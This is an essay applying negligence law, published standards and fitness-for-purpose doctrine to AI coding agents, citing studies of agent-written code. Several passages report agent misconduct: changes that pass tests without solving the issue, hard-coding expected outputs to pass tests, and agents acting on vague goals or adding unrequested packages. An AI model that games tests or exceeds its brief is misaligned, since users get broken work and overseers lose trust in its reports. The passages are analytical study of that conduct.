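American courts often call the equivalent duty workmanlike performance, and its scope varies by state. In *Melody Home Mfg. Co. v. Barnes* (Spears, 1987), the buyers of a persistently damp prefabricated house found a problem with a sink drain inside a wall and sued the manufacturer over its repairs. The Texas Supreme Court held that a business repairing or modifying "existing tangible goods or property" impliedly promises to do it in a good and workmanlike manner. The court did not let businesses disclaim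 this promise (LexPlug, *Melody Home Manufacturing Co. v. Barnes*). Texas courts do not extend it to professional services, because a client can already sue a bad lawyer, for example, for negligence or breach of contract.

In a case about a house with a septic system, a Tennessee court distinguished the work from its result. The builder had to construct the system in a workmanlike manner, but the implied warranty "does not guarantee that the septic system will perform adequately". Medicine has the same rule. In *Hesler v. California Hospital Co* (1918), the Supreme Court of California quoted an earlier judgment that "no practitioner can be required to guarantee results", because medicine and surgery are too uncertain.

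### The responsible body of peers

Courts measure care by what competent members of the same profession would do. The leading English case began in 1954, when John Bolam, who had depression, received electroconvulsive therapy at Friern Hospital in London. MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* (2021) reports that the doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, did not restrain him and had not warned him that the treatment could break bones, although six other patients at the hospital had suffered fractures. The seizure dislocated both his hips and fractured his pelvis.

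Psychiatrists disagreed about all of this at the trial. One called the lack of restraint "foolhardy". Others thought relaxants were themselves dangerous and a full account of the risks might drive patients away. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body" of doctors skilled in the same field, even if other doctors take the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

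The Bolam test now applies well beyond medicine. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, written for surveyors, notes that it is widely accepted as the test of professional negligence in all fields. *The Consumer Rights Act*, official guidance for businesses, describes the contractual duty in much the same way, as the standard any reasonably skilled professional in the field would provide.

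Under the test, neither later events nor disagreement among professionals is enough to prove negligence. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, Lord Scarman said the patient had to show that no responsible body of doctors would at the time have approved the decision to operate, even if later events had proved the operation unnecessary.

### When the peers are wrong

An obvious objection to Bolam is that if a whole profession works badly, none of its members is negligent. The House of Lords dealt with this in 1997, in a case about two-year-old Patrick Bolitho. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998) recounts that he was in hospital with breathing difficulties when he had two frightening episodes. Staff called the senior doctor, Dr Horn, each time, but no doctor came. After a third episode his heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage.

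The health authority admitted that a doctor should have come. But only intubation (putting a tube into his airway) could have prevented the cardiac arrest, and Dr Horn said she would not have intubated him. The claim therefore depended on whether a competent doctor could have decided against it. Five experts said any competent doctor would have intubated him, and three disagreed. The trial judge had some sympathy with the argument for intubation, but he would not replace the experts' views with his own, and the family lost in every court.

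Lord Browne-Wilkinson nevertheless accepted that a judge may disregard expert opinion that "cannot be logically supported at all", though he expected this to happen very seldom. He cited the earlier case of Hucks v Cole, in which a doctor withheld penicillin from a patient although he knew that her infected skin could lead to septicaemia. Several distinguished doctors said they would have done the same, but the court still found him negligent. Lord Justice Sachs reasoned that judges must look hard at a professional practice of knowingly taking a grave risk, "particularly if the risk can be easily and inexpensively avoided". Giving penicillin was an easy precaution, whereas intubation would have meant anaesthetising and ventilating a small child.

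*The Bolam Test Lives On* criticises the Lords for leaving so much to the medical profession. Choosing between competing witnesses is a judge's ordinary work, and a judge who preferred the five experts to the three would still have been relying on medical opinion. The criticism is fair for Bolitho itself, but the penicillin case is easier to defend under either approach because the precaution cost so little.

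### Specialists, trainees and advice outside the brief

McNair's standard was that of a person "exercising and professing to have that special skill". A heart specialist must therefore match the skill of other heart specialists, but a family doctor need not. The standard also works against beginners, because courts judge them by the job they are doing rather than by their experience. A beginner can still meet it by getting help. In Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority (1986), a junior doctor put a tube into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery. The Court of Appeal held that he had not been negligent, because he had asked a more senior doctor to check his work.

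Professionals do not normally have to look for problems outside the job they accepted, but they may have to mention one they come across. For example, Mr Justice Laddie said in 2002 that a dentist who is treating one tooth and notices that the next one is decaying should tell the patient.

The rules are stricter for advice about the job itself. In Montgomery (2015), the UK Supreme Court required doctors to take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, so the profession's view does not decide whether a risk is material.

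The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) concerned a cardiologist who had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient who later died. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that the court returned to the peer test for deciding which treatments are reasonable alternatives. But once a doctor has identified them, she cannot mention only the one she prefers. It would be sensible to apply the same division to an AI agent, which can use professional practice to decide which methods are worth considering but should tell the principal if they differ in a way that matters to her.

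### Professionals who use AI

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. This statement, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, explains how existing law applies to harm caused by AI and does not propose changes. It does not bind the courts, but English judges have directly adopted earlier taskforce statements, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*.

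AI has no legal personality, so the duty of care falls on the people who use it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a court would hear expert evidence about what a reasonable professional doing the task should have done. The answer would be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Legal Futures lists some likely failures, such as using an untested system for client work or not overseeing its output. A professional might also be negligent for refusing to use AI, and the taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is extremely effective at finding tumours.

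The High Court had already dealt with AI-assisted material that had not been adequately checked in Cork v Smith (2026). Perrault, a solicitor writing in the Law Gazette, says the law firm apologised and reported itself to its regulator. She sees no sign of a separate standard of care for work done with AI. She worries most about subtle mistakes, such as a summary that leaves out an important qualification, because the text around them is so polished.

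These duties do not cover every loss. A doctor who reasonably relies on an AI system's wrong output may not have been negligent. The patient might then try to sue the developer, but the Law Gazette notes that the UK's strict liability for defective products does not extend to pure software. Proving that an AI system caused a loss can also be difficult. Lavy considers that problem more theoretical than real, since courts have found ways to handle other hard cases of causation, such as claims over mesothelioma, an asbestos-related cancer. Even a principal who takes care in choosing and supervising an agent cannot be sure that the agent will work carefully.

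### Which professional an agent should match

The taskforce compares a human professional with others of "comparable rank/specialism". An AI agent has no rank, and a language model will attempt work from almost any specialism, so the task is a better guide to the standard of care than the model. Exporting orders is a job for a competent developer who handles customer data, but an agent that starts correcting the tax calculation needs some knowledge of tax. If it can't meet that standard, it can ask someone to check its work, as the junior doctor did.

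Price and speed also affect what a customer can expect. According to the notes to the 2015 Act, a consumer might expect less care from a quick, cheap repair than from an expensive, thorough one. This reasoning applies less to an agent charging a few cents for a few minutes' work. A cheap repairer skips checks because they take paid time, but an agent can do many of them in seconds. Working for free does not remove the duty either. A California decision published by FindLaw approved an instruction that a doctor who treats a patient for free must still use ordinary care and skill.

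In the export task, a competent developer would check the number of orders and the total in the file against the order system before handing the file over. An agent should do the same, whatever the owner pays. If the accountants' software then rejected the file for a reason nobody could have foreseen, the agent would have taken reasonable care, although the owner would still lack a usable file.

Vos (2024), in *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, asked how a court could decide that using an AI system with 99% accuracy shows due care while using one with 95% does not. This is a hard question about choosing a tool, but it matters less in judging a particular piece of work. Under the Bolam test a court judges what the professional did on that occasion, so a surgeon's excellent record doesn't excuse one careless operation.

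### What maintainers thought of agents' code

In March 2026, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a study that came close to a peer test. Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers came from three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, and 265 of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

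They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. The models' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated test scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

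METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure, which is about 13 points either way for a sample of 47. The figure also shows that METR's test is stricter than the legal one. Maintainers rejected nearly a third of changes that their own projects had once accepted, and under Bolam such disagreement between competent people would favour the author, because one maintainer's rejection doesn't prove that no responsible maintainer would have approved the code.

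The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection.

| Reason | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Code quality | Wordy code, poor style or disregard of the project's standards |
| Breaks other code | The change solves the issue but damages something else |
| Core functionality | The change has bugs or does not solve the issue |

The kinds of failure changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't properly solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many test failures were replaced by complaints about code quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

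METR does not conclude that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, on old issues whose accepted solutions they might have recognized. But they ignored missing tests, which made the review easier for the agents.

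Models have improved a lot since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these merge rates are a poor estimate of what current agents would achieve. The TestJack audit, which included newer models such as GPT-5.6-sol, rejected only a small share of passing submissions on SWE-bench Verified. The two rejection rates aren't directly comparable, because the audit checked only for broken requirements, not clumsy code. Still, it suggests that serious failures hidden behind passing tests have become fairly uncommon on this benchmark, though the audit rejected a far larger share of passing submissions on DeepSWE.

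### Whether the bar rises

The standard of reasonable care changes as professions adopt new tools. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the taskforce's view that competent professionals may come to need techniques that were once uncommon or did not exist. But the standard can lag well behind the technology. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI Revolution* explains that American law compares architects and engineers with their peers and does not expect them to adopt every feasible advance.

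For an AI agent, how fast the standard of care changes depends on who counts as its peers. If its peers are human developers, the standard changes only as fast as their practice does, and a strong model may meet it easily. If its peers are other agents, the standard could rise with every new release, but a bad habit that the models share would also become accepted practice. METR expects that maintainers' own standards may shift as agents write and review more code. Vos raised the further problem that people may eventually find machines' work too difficult or expensive to check. No human peers would then be in a position to judge it.

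The penicillin case is useful because it doesn't depend on what most practitioners do. In the UnderSpecBench experiment, agents often acted on a vague target when they could have asked. Even if every agent deleted old folders without checking for a backup, that would be a poor defence, because checking takes seconds and the files may be impossible to recover.

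## Published professional standards as default requirements

Judging an agent by its peers works poorly if the peers are careless or can't be identified. A published standard offers a more definite test. Professional and public bodies have written detailed rules on security, accessibility and data handling, and a default rule could hold an agent to the relevant ones even if its instruction doesn't mention them. Recent experiments suggest that agents often miss these rules unless someone points them out, and sometimes apply them excessively once told.

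### How a standard comes to bind

A contract can adopt a standard by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. If a clause requires a website to meet WCAG 2.2, W3C's current Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, every requirement at the agreed level becomes an express term. A subcontractor or AI agent may work on the site without seeing that clause, but the company that signed the contract remains liable. Such clauses are common, and W3C's *Guidelines to Make Your No-Code Website Tool Accessible* notes that buyers often make accessibility a condition of purchase.

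Legislation can also make a published standard a requirement. Once a city adopts a building code, a builder must follow it even if the homeowner has never heard of it. Accessibility law is less uniform. The Americans with Disabilities Act dates from 1990, before WCAG existed, and the European Accessibility Act covers only certain products and services, including online shopping. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) therefore goes too far in describing both acts as requiring any published website to comply, with WCAG 2.2 as the reference.

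A standard that no contract or statute has adopted can still be evidence of what competent people do. An expert may cite it under the peer test of care, and the other side may answer that it didn't suit the job or that another method was just as safe.

### The tugs without radios

The Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932) is the classic American case on how far a trade's practice can protect its members. Two barges sank in a storm while tugs were towing them. According to Casebriefs' *The T. J. Hooper*, the cargo owners sued the barges' owner, who brought in the tugs' owner, and the trial court held both liable because all the vessels were unseaworthy.

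The tugs had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Whitney's *Economics 319* reproduces Judge Learned Hand's explanation that the sets on board were the crew's own and "partly a toy". Only one shipping line supplied radios to its tugs, but a suitable set was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously a protection for the barges. Hand accepted that common practice usually shows what is prudent, but said a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts therefore make the final decision, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

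Later courts have often quoted that line. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists a New York case from 2000 in which an expert conceded that a trucker could not ignore temperature instructions just because they were missing from the bill of lading, the document that travels with the cargo.

Hand's reasoning about tug owners' practice also limits how far published standards can be relied on. A lagging trade can publish its own practice as a standard, and a standard can contain a mistake, as one for wind-turbine foundations did. On the web, accessibility standards are ahead of common practice. Tschoner (2025) reports in *A11y-Bench* that over 94% of homepages violate standards such as WCAG, so a developer who builds an inaccessible page is doing what most others do. Hand would probably not have accepted that excuse if the page was easy to fix.

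Departing from a standard can also be justified. Security checklists often require protective settings on cookies, the small files a site stores in a visitor's browser, but a service that sets no cookies doesn't need them. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's cloud storage, which has encrypted new files automatically since January 2023, so a program that never turns on encryption still stores encrypted files. An agent that departs from a rule for a reason like this should explain it to its principal, who can then check it.

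### Four standards and the size of the job

Standards differ a lot in how easily anyone can check finished work against them. The four below include SOC 2, which comes from the accountancy profession.

| Standard | What it requires | Whether the finished work shows compliance | Fit with a small job |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP ASVS | Specific protections in web applications, such as access control and input checks | Mostly, since its items are written for verification | Good if the agent picks the relevant items |
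| WCAG 2.2 | Pages that disabled people can use, with readable contrast, labels and keyboard access | Partly, because some criteria need human judgment | Good for a web page, irrelevant to most data files |
| NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | Sound practice across an organization, including defining security requirements and designing to meet them | Very little, because most of the evidence is in records of how people worked | Poor as a checklist for one task |
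| SOC 2 | Broad objectives for protecting customers' data, which an auditor examines | Only after someone turns the objectives into technical checks | Poor as a whole, though single controls can be useful |

*Incorporating Verification Standards for Security Requirements Generation from Functional Specifications* (2025) counts 277 live requirements in version 4.0.3 of the standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit. A newer version has since replaced it. The standard has three levels because some programs, such as a ten-line script, should not have to meet every requirement. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, describes a security manual that similarly sets an application's level from its exposure, the sensitivity of its data and the impact of a failure.

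Automated tools can easily measure WCAG's contrast ratios, but they have trouble checking whether a picture's description makes sense. Language models may help. In *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs*, Calò, Gurita and De Russis (2026) added semantic errors to web pages, and language models acting as judges found 80–92% of them.

### Naming a standard and spelling it out

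*Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* measures how much adding one sentence to a prompt changes the compliance of the resulting code. Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each wrote four programs twice, once from a prompt that described only the task and once from a prompt that added that the data was sensitive and SOC 2 applied. Each program's score is the share of 12–15 checklist items it satisfied.

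| Program | SOC 2 unmentioned | SOC 2 named |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Database configuration | 77–88% | 100% |
| Upload page for personal documents | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Cloud storage tool | 47–50% | 87–100% |

The paper reports a gain of 23–50 points, but its results range from 0, for Fable 5's login service, to 50. Without prompting, the models did best when a protection was part of the usual way to write the code. Login code normally scrambles passwords before storing them, and the database format has a setting for encryption. The storage tool needed extra commands that the task gave no reason to write. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because it is based on four tasks and was proposed after the results were known.

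Even when the instructions named SOC 2, none of the login services had a hook for a second login factor, such as a code sent to a phone, or a way to close old accounts. Each figure comes from a single attempt, so small differences mean little.

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* compares more levels of detail in instructions, this time for accessibility. Eight models built page components from 32 prompts, five times each. When the instructions didn't mention accessibility, 12% of the results passed every automated check. The shortest instruction, which Fairchild quotes in *AI-generated accessibility, an update* as "All output MUST be accessible", raised the pass rate to 37%. A basic instruction file raised it to 60%. A skill (a package of guidance that an agent loads when relevant) with checklists for each kind of component raised it to 82%, and to 86% when the agent also reviewed its own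 work against them.

The one-line instruction names the goal but not WCAG, so it doesn't quite test whether naming the standard helps. The scoring is also stricter than in the SOC 2 experiment, because one failed check fails the whole result. But most of the improvement in this test came from guidance longer than one sentence.

Huq and colleagues had three coding agents, running GPT-5.6-sol, Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models, build 90 websites from prompts that didn't mention accessibility. All 90 had accessibility violations, including text with too little contrast, although 80 passed every functional test. The agents evidently had some idea of the requirement, since they mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, but they didn't perform an accessibility check in any run.

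Two security experiments included the requirements in the prompt. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 build 400 applications from 100 descriptions, with and without a paragraph of specific security requirements. With the paragraph, scanners reported 35% fewer problems, between 13 and 14 per application instead of about 20. The effect was similar for both agents.

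Farinha gave an agent requirements selected for each task just before it wrote the code. On 59 Python tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. On 28 larger tasks from the BaxBench benchmark, 18 of the 21 working programs (86%) resisted every attack, compared with 17 of 26 (65%) without the requirements. The second result is weaker because it compares so few programs.

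Farinha distinguishes a model's inability to implement a protection from its failure to infer that the task calls for one. If stating the requirement fixes the problem, the model could already implement the protection. Many of the failures above seem to be of the second kind, which is encouraging for the use of standards as defaults.

Some failures persist despite explicit instructions. In the original *BaxBench* (2025) results, a flaw that lets attackers forge log entries occurred at a rate of 0.96 in the logging task, even though the prompt included warnings about specific weaknesses. Newer models may have improved, since Farinha's agent went from passing none of nine log-forgery tests to passing all nine, though on a different benchmark. In June 2026, Gustafson pointed to a bug report that Claude Code treated accessibility fixes as optional even though accessibility was a project requirement.

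The wording of the standard also affects how well models follow it. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) had models draft the privacy impact assessments that European data protection law requires for risky uses of personal data. The drafts often omitted people's rights over their data and the duty to collect no more data than necessary. Documents drafted under a more structured set of rules were more complete, but adding detail to the instructions made their technical format less reliable.

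Naming a standard is therefore useful but often not enough. It works best for protections the model already associates with the task. The instructions need to state any others separately, and a person or a program has to check the result.

### Complying too much

Andročec's security paragraph included rules for passwords and login sessions. In 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions involved no users, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those built without it. The agents treated rules for how to build a login as a request to build one. With the paragraph, the average number of outside packages roughly doubled, from about 3 to more than 6.

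Those packages also brought risks. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54, but serious warnings about outside packages rose from 198 to 344. The increase came from three packages the agents had chosen to store passwords, sessions or data. Twelve applications met the same requirements using only alternatives to these three, and none had a serious warning. The sample is small and the agents chose the packages themselves, but naming a suitable package in the prompt would be an easy precaution.

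Code that follows a standard strictly can also stop working for its intended users. Huq and colleagues repeated 24 of their website builds with a popular accessibility skill. The average accessibility score rose from 88.1 to 92.1 out of 100, but the share of functional tests passed fell from 97.4% to 78.4%. A narrower skill that checked only contrast improved accessibility about as much and lowered the pass rate by only about 3 percentage points. The narrower skill is clearly the better choice for a principal who wants a usable website.

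The benchmark wrongly failed some of the programs that Farinha's agents wrote, because its tests used values the programs rejected, such as the password "pass1" and card numbers with invalid check digits. Partly for this reason, the share of programs that were both secure and fully functional did not improve significantly on either benchmark.

### Whether standards should apply by default

The main argument for using standards as defaults is that many principals don't know what to ask for. Someone who has never heard of contrast ratios won't put them in a prompt, and only about 15% of context files mention security. Standards are also public, so the principal, the agent and a later reviewer can all read the same rule. The hay dealers who could not agree on what a bale was had no such rule to consult. If a rule works badly, its publisher can revise it for everyone.

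Checking compliance is harder than it sounds. In the SOC 2 experiment, the results of a simple text-matching scanner differed from a model grader's on 27 of 216 judgments. In one case, the scanner classified a rule that blocked open access as open access. It also passed a database that would lose its data on deletion outside production, because the code calculated that setting instead of writing it out.

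Following standards also costs money. Microsoft's most successful method used about 5.5 times as many input tokens as building without guidance. The extra expense may be reasonable for a public website but wasteful for a page that one person will use once.

Meeting one requirement can break another, even within the same code. Some agents in Huq and colleagues' experiment gave buttons longer hidden descriptions to help blind users, but the descriptions no longer contained the visible words, which people who control a computer by voice rely on. An agent that adds one fix at a time needs to rerun the whole check afterwards.

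The people who write a standard may also shape it to suit themselves, a problem known as capture. Consultants benefit from rules that require their services, and large firms can afford paperwork that small rivals can't. The experiments don't measure capture, but two of them come from interested parties. The SOC 2 paper's author works at Vanta, which sells compliance software, and Farinha tested a manual he wrote himself. Both published their materials, so others can examine the rules they chose.

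On balance, specific clauses make better defaults than whole standards. An agent can reasonably apply the few clauses relevant to its task, such as those on passwords, personal data or public pages, unless the principal decides otherwise or there is a good reason to depart from them. The principal cannot override a clause that has become law.

In the export task, the relevant code for the card numbers is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the shop probably accepted in its contract with the bank that handles its card payments. The standard requires merchants to keep no more card data than they need and to make any full card numbers they store unreadable. The accountants need dates, amounts and tax, so the agent should leave the card numbers out of the file and tell the owner. Encrypting and sending them would be another case of complying too much.

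## Fitness for purpose and compliance with a specification

An export that leaves out the card numbers could meet every relevant published standard and still be useless to the accountants if their software can't open it. Taking reasonable care doesn't guarantee a working file either. In contract law, separate implied terms require goods to be of acceptable quality and fit for the buyer's purpose, and a supplier can break these terms even if it worked carefully. Courts have also held suppliers liable for failing to achieve a result that the contract expressly required, even when the customer's own specification made that result impossible.

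### Ordinary and particular purposes

Section 14 of the UK's *Sale of Goods Act 1979* adds two terms to a contract when a business sells goods. One requires the goods to be of satisfactory quality, which is the standard a reasonable person would accept given the description, the price and other relevant circumstances. Quality can include fitness for all the common uses of such goods, as well as appearance, safety, durability and freedom from minor defects. The term doesn't cover a fault that the seller pointed out before the sale, or one that the buyer's inspection should have revealed.

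The other term requires the goods to be reasonably fit for a particular purpose, even an unusual one, if the buyer made that purpose known to the seller in words or by implication. The term doesn't apply if the circumstances show that the buyer did not rely on the seller's skill or judgment, or relied on it unreasonably.

American law has a similar pair of rules. Section 2-314 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires a merchant's goods to be merchantable, which includes being fit for their ordinary purposes, and section 2-315 covers fitness for a particular purpose. The official comments (D.C. Council, 1963) illustrate the difference with shoes. People generally use shoes to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer has picked a pair for climbing mountains.

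Under American law, the buyer does not have to prove that the seller knew the purpose, only that the seller had reason to realize it. The buyer must also have relied on the seller's judgment. A buyer who insists on a particular brand has not done so, but one who buys the brand on the seller's recommendation may well have.

These duties are stricter than the duty of care. NWTF (2012) summarizes Frost v Aylesbury Dairy, a 1905 case in which a woman died of typhoid from infected milk. Her husband sued, and the court held that the milk was unfit even though no amount of skill would have let the dairy detect the infection. The dairy would probably have won if it had owed only reasonable care. According to the D.C. Council's comments on section 2-314, an American seller can still use evidence of care, but only to cast doubt on whether the goods were defective.

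### Digital content

Laws about goods are hard to apply to software. Blake Morgan's *Digital content in the consumer world* reports that Lady Justice Gloster felt unable to ignore the many decisions that distinguish tangible from intangible things. She also noted that Parliament had created a new category of "digital content" for consumers instead of extending the definition of goods to software.

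The terms for digital content in the *Consumer Rights Act 2015* closely follow those for goods. The Act's official notes give the example of a parent who asks for educational software for a pre-school child. Software that only an older child can use would not be fit for that purpose, however good it is.

Under the Act, if a consumer uses a trial version before buying, the full product must still match the trader's description, even if it matches or improves on the trial. However, the consumer can't complain about a quality defect that a reasonable examination of the trial would have revealed.

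*Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) covers digital content and services for consumers, including software that a trader develops to the consumer's specifications. The product must meet the contract's requirements and have the qualities normal for its type, such as compatibility, accessibility and security. A trader can depart from what is normal only by telling the consumer about the specific difference and getting her separate, express agreement to it.

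The laws differ in what makes a supplier responsible for a particular purpose.

| Type of contract | How the supplier learns the purpose | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| British sale of goods | The buyer makes it known, expressly or by implication | No term if the buyer did not rely on the seller, or could not reasonably do so |
| American sale of goods | The seller has reason to know it | The buyer must actually rely on the seller, who must have reason to know this |
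| British digital content | The consumer makes it known, expressly or by implication | The same as for a British sale of goods |
| EU digital content and services | The consumer makes it known by the time of the contract | The trader must accept the purpose |

The shop owner is running a business, so neither set of consumer rules would protect her. The conditions in the table are still a useful guide to when a user can fairly expect an agent to deliver a result that works.

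### The foundations at Robin Rigg

In *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (Neuberger, 2017), the UK Supreme Court decided who should pay €26.25 million to repair the foundations of two offshore wind farms. The energy company E.ON had hired the contractor MT Højgaard to design and install the foundations. The contract expressly required the works to be fit for their purpose, which it defined through E.ON's technical requirements.

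Under one paragraph of those requirements, Højgaard had to prepare the detailed design according to J101, an international standard published by the Norwegian certification agency Det Norske Veritas (DNV). The design also had to "ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement."

Hill Dickinson's *MT Højgaard A/S -v- E.ON* explains how the foundations worked. Each turbine stood on a steel pile driven into the seabed. A steel cylinder fitted over the top of the pile, grout filled the gap between them, and friction kept the cylinder from sliding down. J101 included an equation for the strength of this connection. One of its inputs was δ, the height of the small irregularities on the steel surface, and for rolled steel J101 gave the value

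δ = 0.00037 × Rp,

where Rp is the outer radius of the pile. The piles were just over four metres across, so Rp was about 2,000 mm and δ came to about 0.74 mm. The value was wrong by a factor of about ten. It should have been closer to 0.07 mm, which means the steel was much smoother than the calculation assumed and the connection much weaker.

Because the equation showed more than enough strength, Højgaard left out shear keys, which are ridges that help grout grip steel. DNV then reviewed and certified the design. Because DNV had also written the standard, its approval was a poor check on whether the standard was right.

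Højgaard finished the work in February 2009. That year similar connections began to slip at a Dutch wind farm, Egmond aan Zee, and DNV discovered its mistake and warned the industry. The foundations at Robin Rigg started to fail in April 2010.

The trial judge found that Højgaard had not been negligent but was still liable, because the foundations lacked the 20-year life. The Court of Appeal disagreed because it thought the sentence about 20 years was "too slender a thread" to support such a heavy obligation when the rest of the contract indicated otherwise. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's decision.

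Lord Neuberger thought the 20-year requirement could be a promise either that the foundations would last 20 years or that their design was good enough for them to do so. He leaned toward the promise about the design, partly because the contract barred most claims made more than 24 months after handover.

Even a sound design carried some risk of failure. J101's target was an annual probability of failure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, or roughly 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 over 20 years. Neuberger thought that the promise about the design would allow for this small risk. He did not have to choose between the two meanings, since Højgaard's foundations fell short under either.

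### When the required design cannot produce the required result

An instruction about how to do the work is a design specification, while one about what the result must achieve is a performance specification. E.ON's paragraph contained both kinds. Højgaard argued that the two conflicted and that it should not be liable when it had followed the design standard its customer had chosen.

In paragraph 44 of the judgment, Lord Neuberger described several ways to read a contract whose prescribed design cannot meet its performance requirement. Sometimes the two terms are inconsistent. In many contracts, the contractor has to improve the design where following it would produce an inadequate result. In others, the performance requirement applies only to the parts of the design that the customer left open. The right reading depends on the contract, but he thought courts generally enforce the performance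 requirement and leave the risk with the contractor who agreed to meet it.

He relied on several older cases. In an 1885 Scottish case, a shipbuilder had agreed to build a ship that could carry 1,800 tons, using a model the customer had approved. No ship built to that model could carry so much, but the builder still had to pay damages because it had undertaken a contract it could not fulfil. A year later, English judges reached the same result in a case about cast-iron cylinders that had to withstand a certain pressure. They accepted that the customer's plans made a flaw in the cylinders unavoidable, but still held the manufacturer liable.

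The Supreme Court of Canada followed this approach in 1966, when a contractor blamed three defective roofs on the customer's specifications. The contractor had guaranteed that the roofs would stay weather-tight, and the court refused to limit the guarantee to whatever the specifications would allow. In 2012 a court in British Columbia enforced a pipe supplier's guarantee against faulty design even though the customer's specifications had caused the defect. American courts are often more protective of a contractor who follows an owner's faulty design.

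The terms at Robin Rigg were easier to reconcile. E.ON's requirements were expressly minimums, and Højgaard had to identify anything that needed a more rigorous design. Neuberger would have reached the same conclusion without those clauses, because using a smaller δ than the one in J101 would not have broken the contract. Højgaard could therefore have followed the standard and met the 20-year requirement too.

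Højgaard's care was therefore no defense, because E.ON did not need to prove carelessness. Nor was compliance with J101, which satisfied only one of the two requirements. One of the companies had to bear the cost. Making Højgaard pay seems hard, since it was expected to find an error the standard's own publisher had missed, but it had agreed to achieve the result and controlled the design. It was also free to add shear keys, which would apparently have prevented the problem.

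The case decided who pays, so it isn't a reason for an agent to replace a method that its user prescribed. It supports the narrower point that if an instruction sets a minimum, such as a few tests that must pass, the agent can do more than the minimum without disobeying the instruction.

### Whether passing the tests is enough

A test resembles a performance specification but covers only the cases its author chose. American courts have dealt with a similar problem in disputes over goods that met the buyer's specifications but were still unsatisfactory. *Implied Warranties v. Express Specifications Under the Uniform Commercial Code* (Coale and Lynn, 2022) describes two approaches to these disputes.

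Some courts ask whether the buyer's specifications were precise and complete. If they were, the buyer was probably relying on its own expertise. For example, pumps at a smelting plant wore out too quickly, but their manufacturer won because the specifications left no room for its engineering judgment. The owners of the Stardust Hotel lost a claim over carpet whose color became uneven. Their decorator had decided not to specify a more expensive yarn that would have avoided the problem.

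Other courts ask whether the specification required the defect. One case concerned a chemical used in the rubber for Goodrich tires. The specification set the proportions of the substances making up 99.3% of the chemical and left the other 0.7% open. An impurity in that 0.7% ruined the mix. The chemical's manufacturer had met the specification but still lost, because it could have kept the impurity out without departing from the specification.

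Coale and Lynn, who were lawyers in a dispute of this kind, prefer to ask whether the specifications were complete. They point out that parties sometimes deliberately leave a point open, perhaps in return for a lower price. They add that a specification made up of tests doesn't determine what a product is made of, so it can hardly require a defect. In one of their cases, a court found no role for implied warranties where the buyer had wanted a particular grade of carbon, provided it passed a named military specification.

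This reasoning suits experts who negotiate a detailed contract, but not someone who types a one-line prompt. A user who asks for passing tests rarely means that nothing else matters. It is more useful to ask, as in the chemical case, whether the agent could have avoided the defect and still followed the instruction. An agent that hard-codes the expected output clearly could have avoided it, because working code can pass the same tests.

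### Agents that passed their examples and failed in use

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far success on given examples carries over to actual use. It had AI coding agents, called builders, produce other agents. Ten Creation tasks required a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Ten Editing tasks required adding features to existing products, and five Optimization tasks involved raising a working agent's benchmark score.

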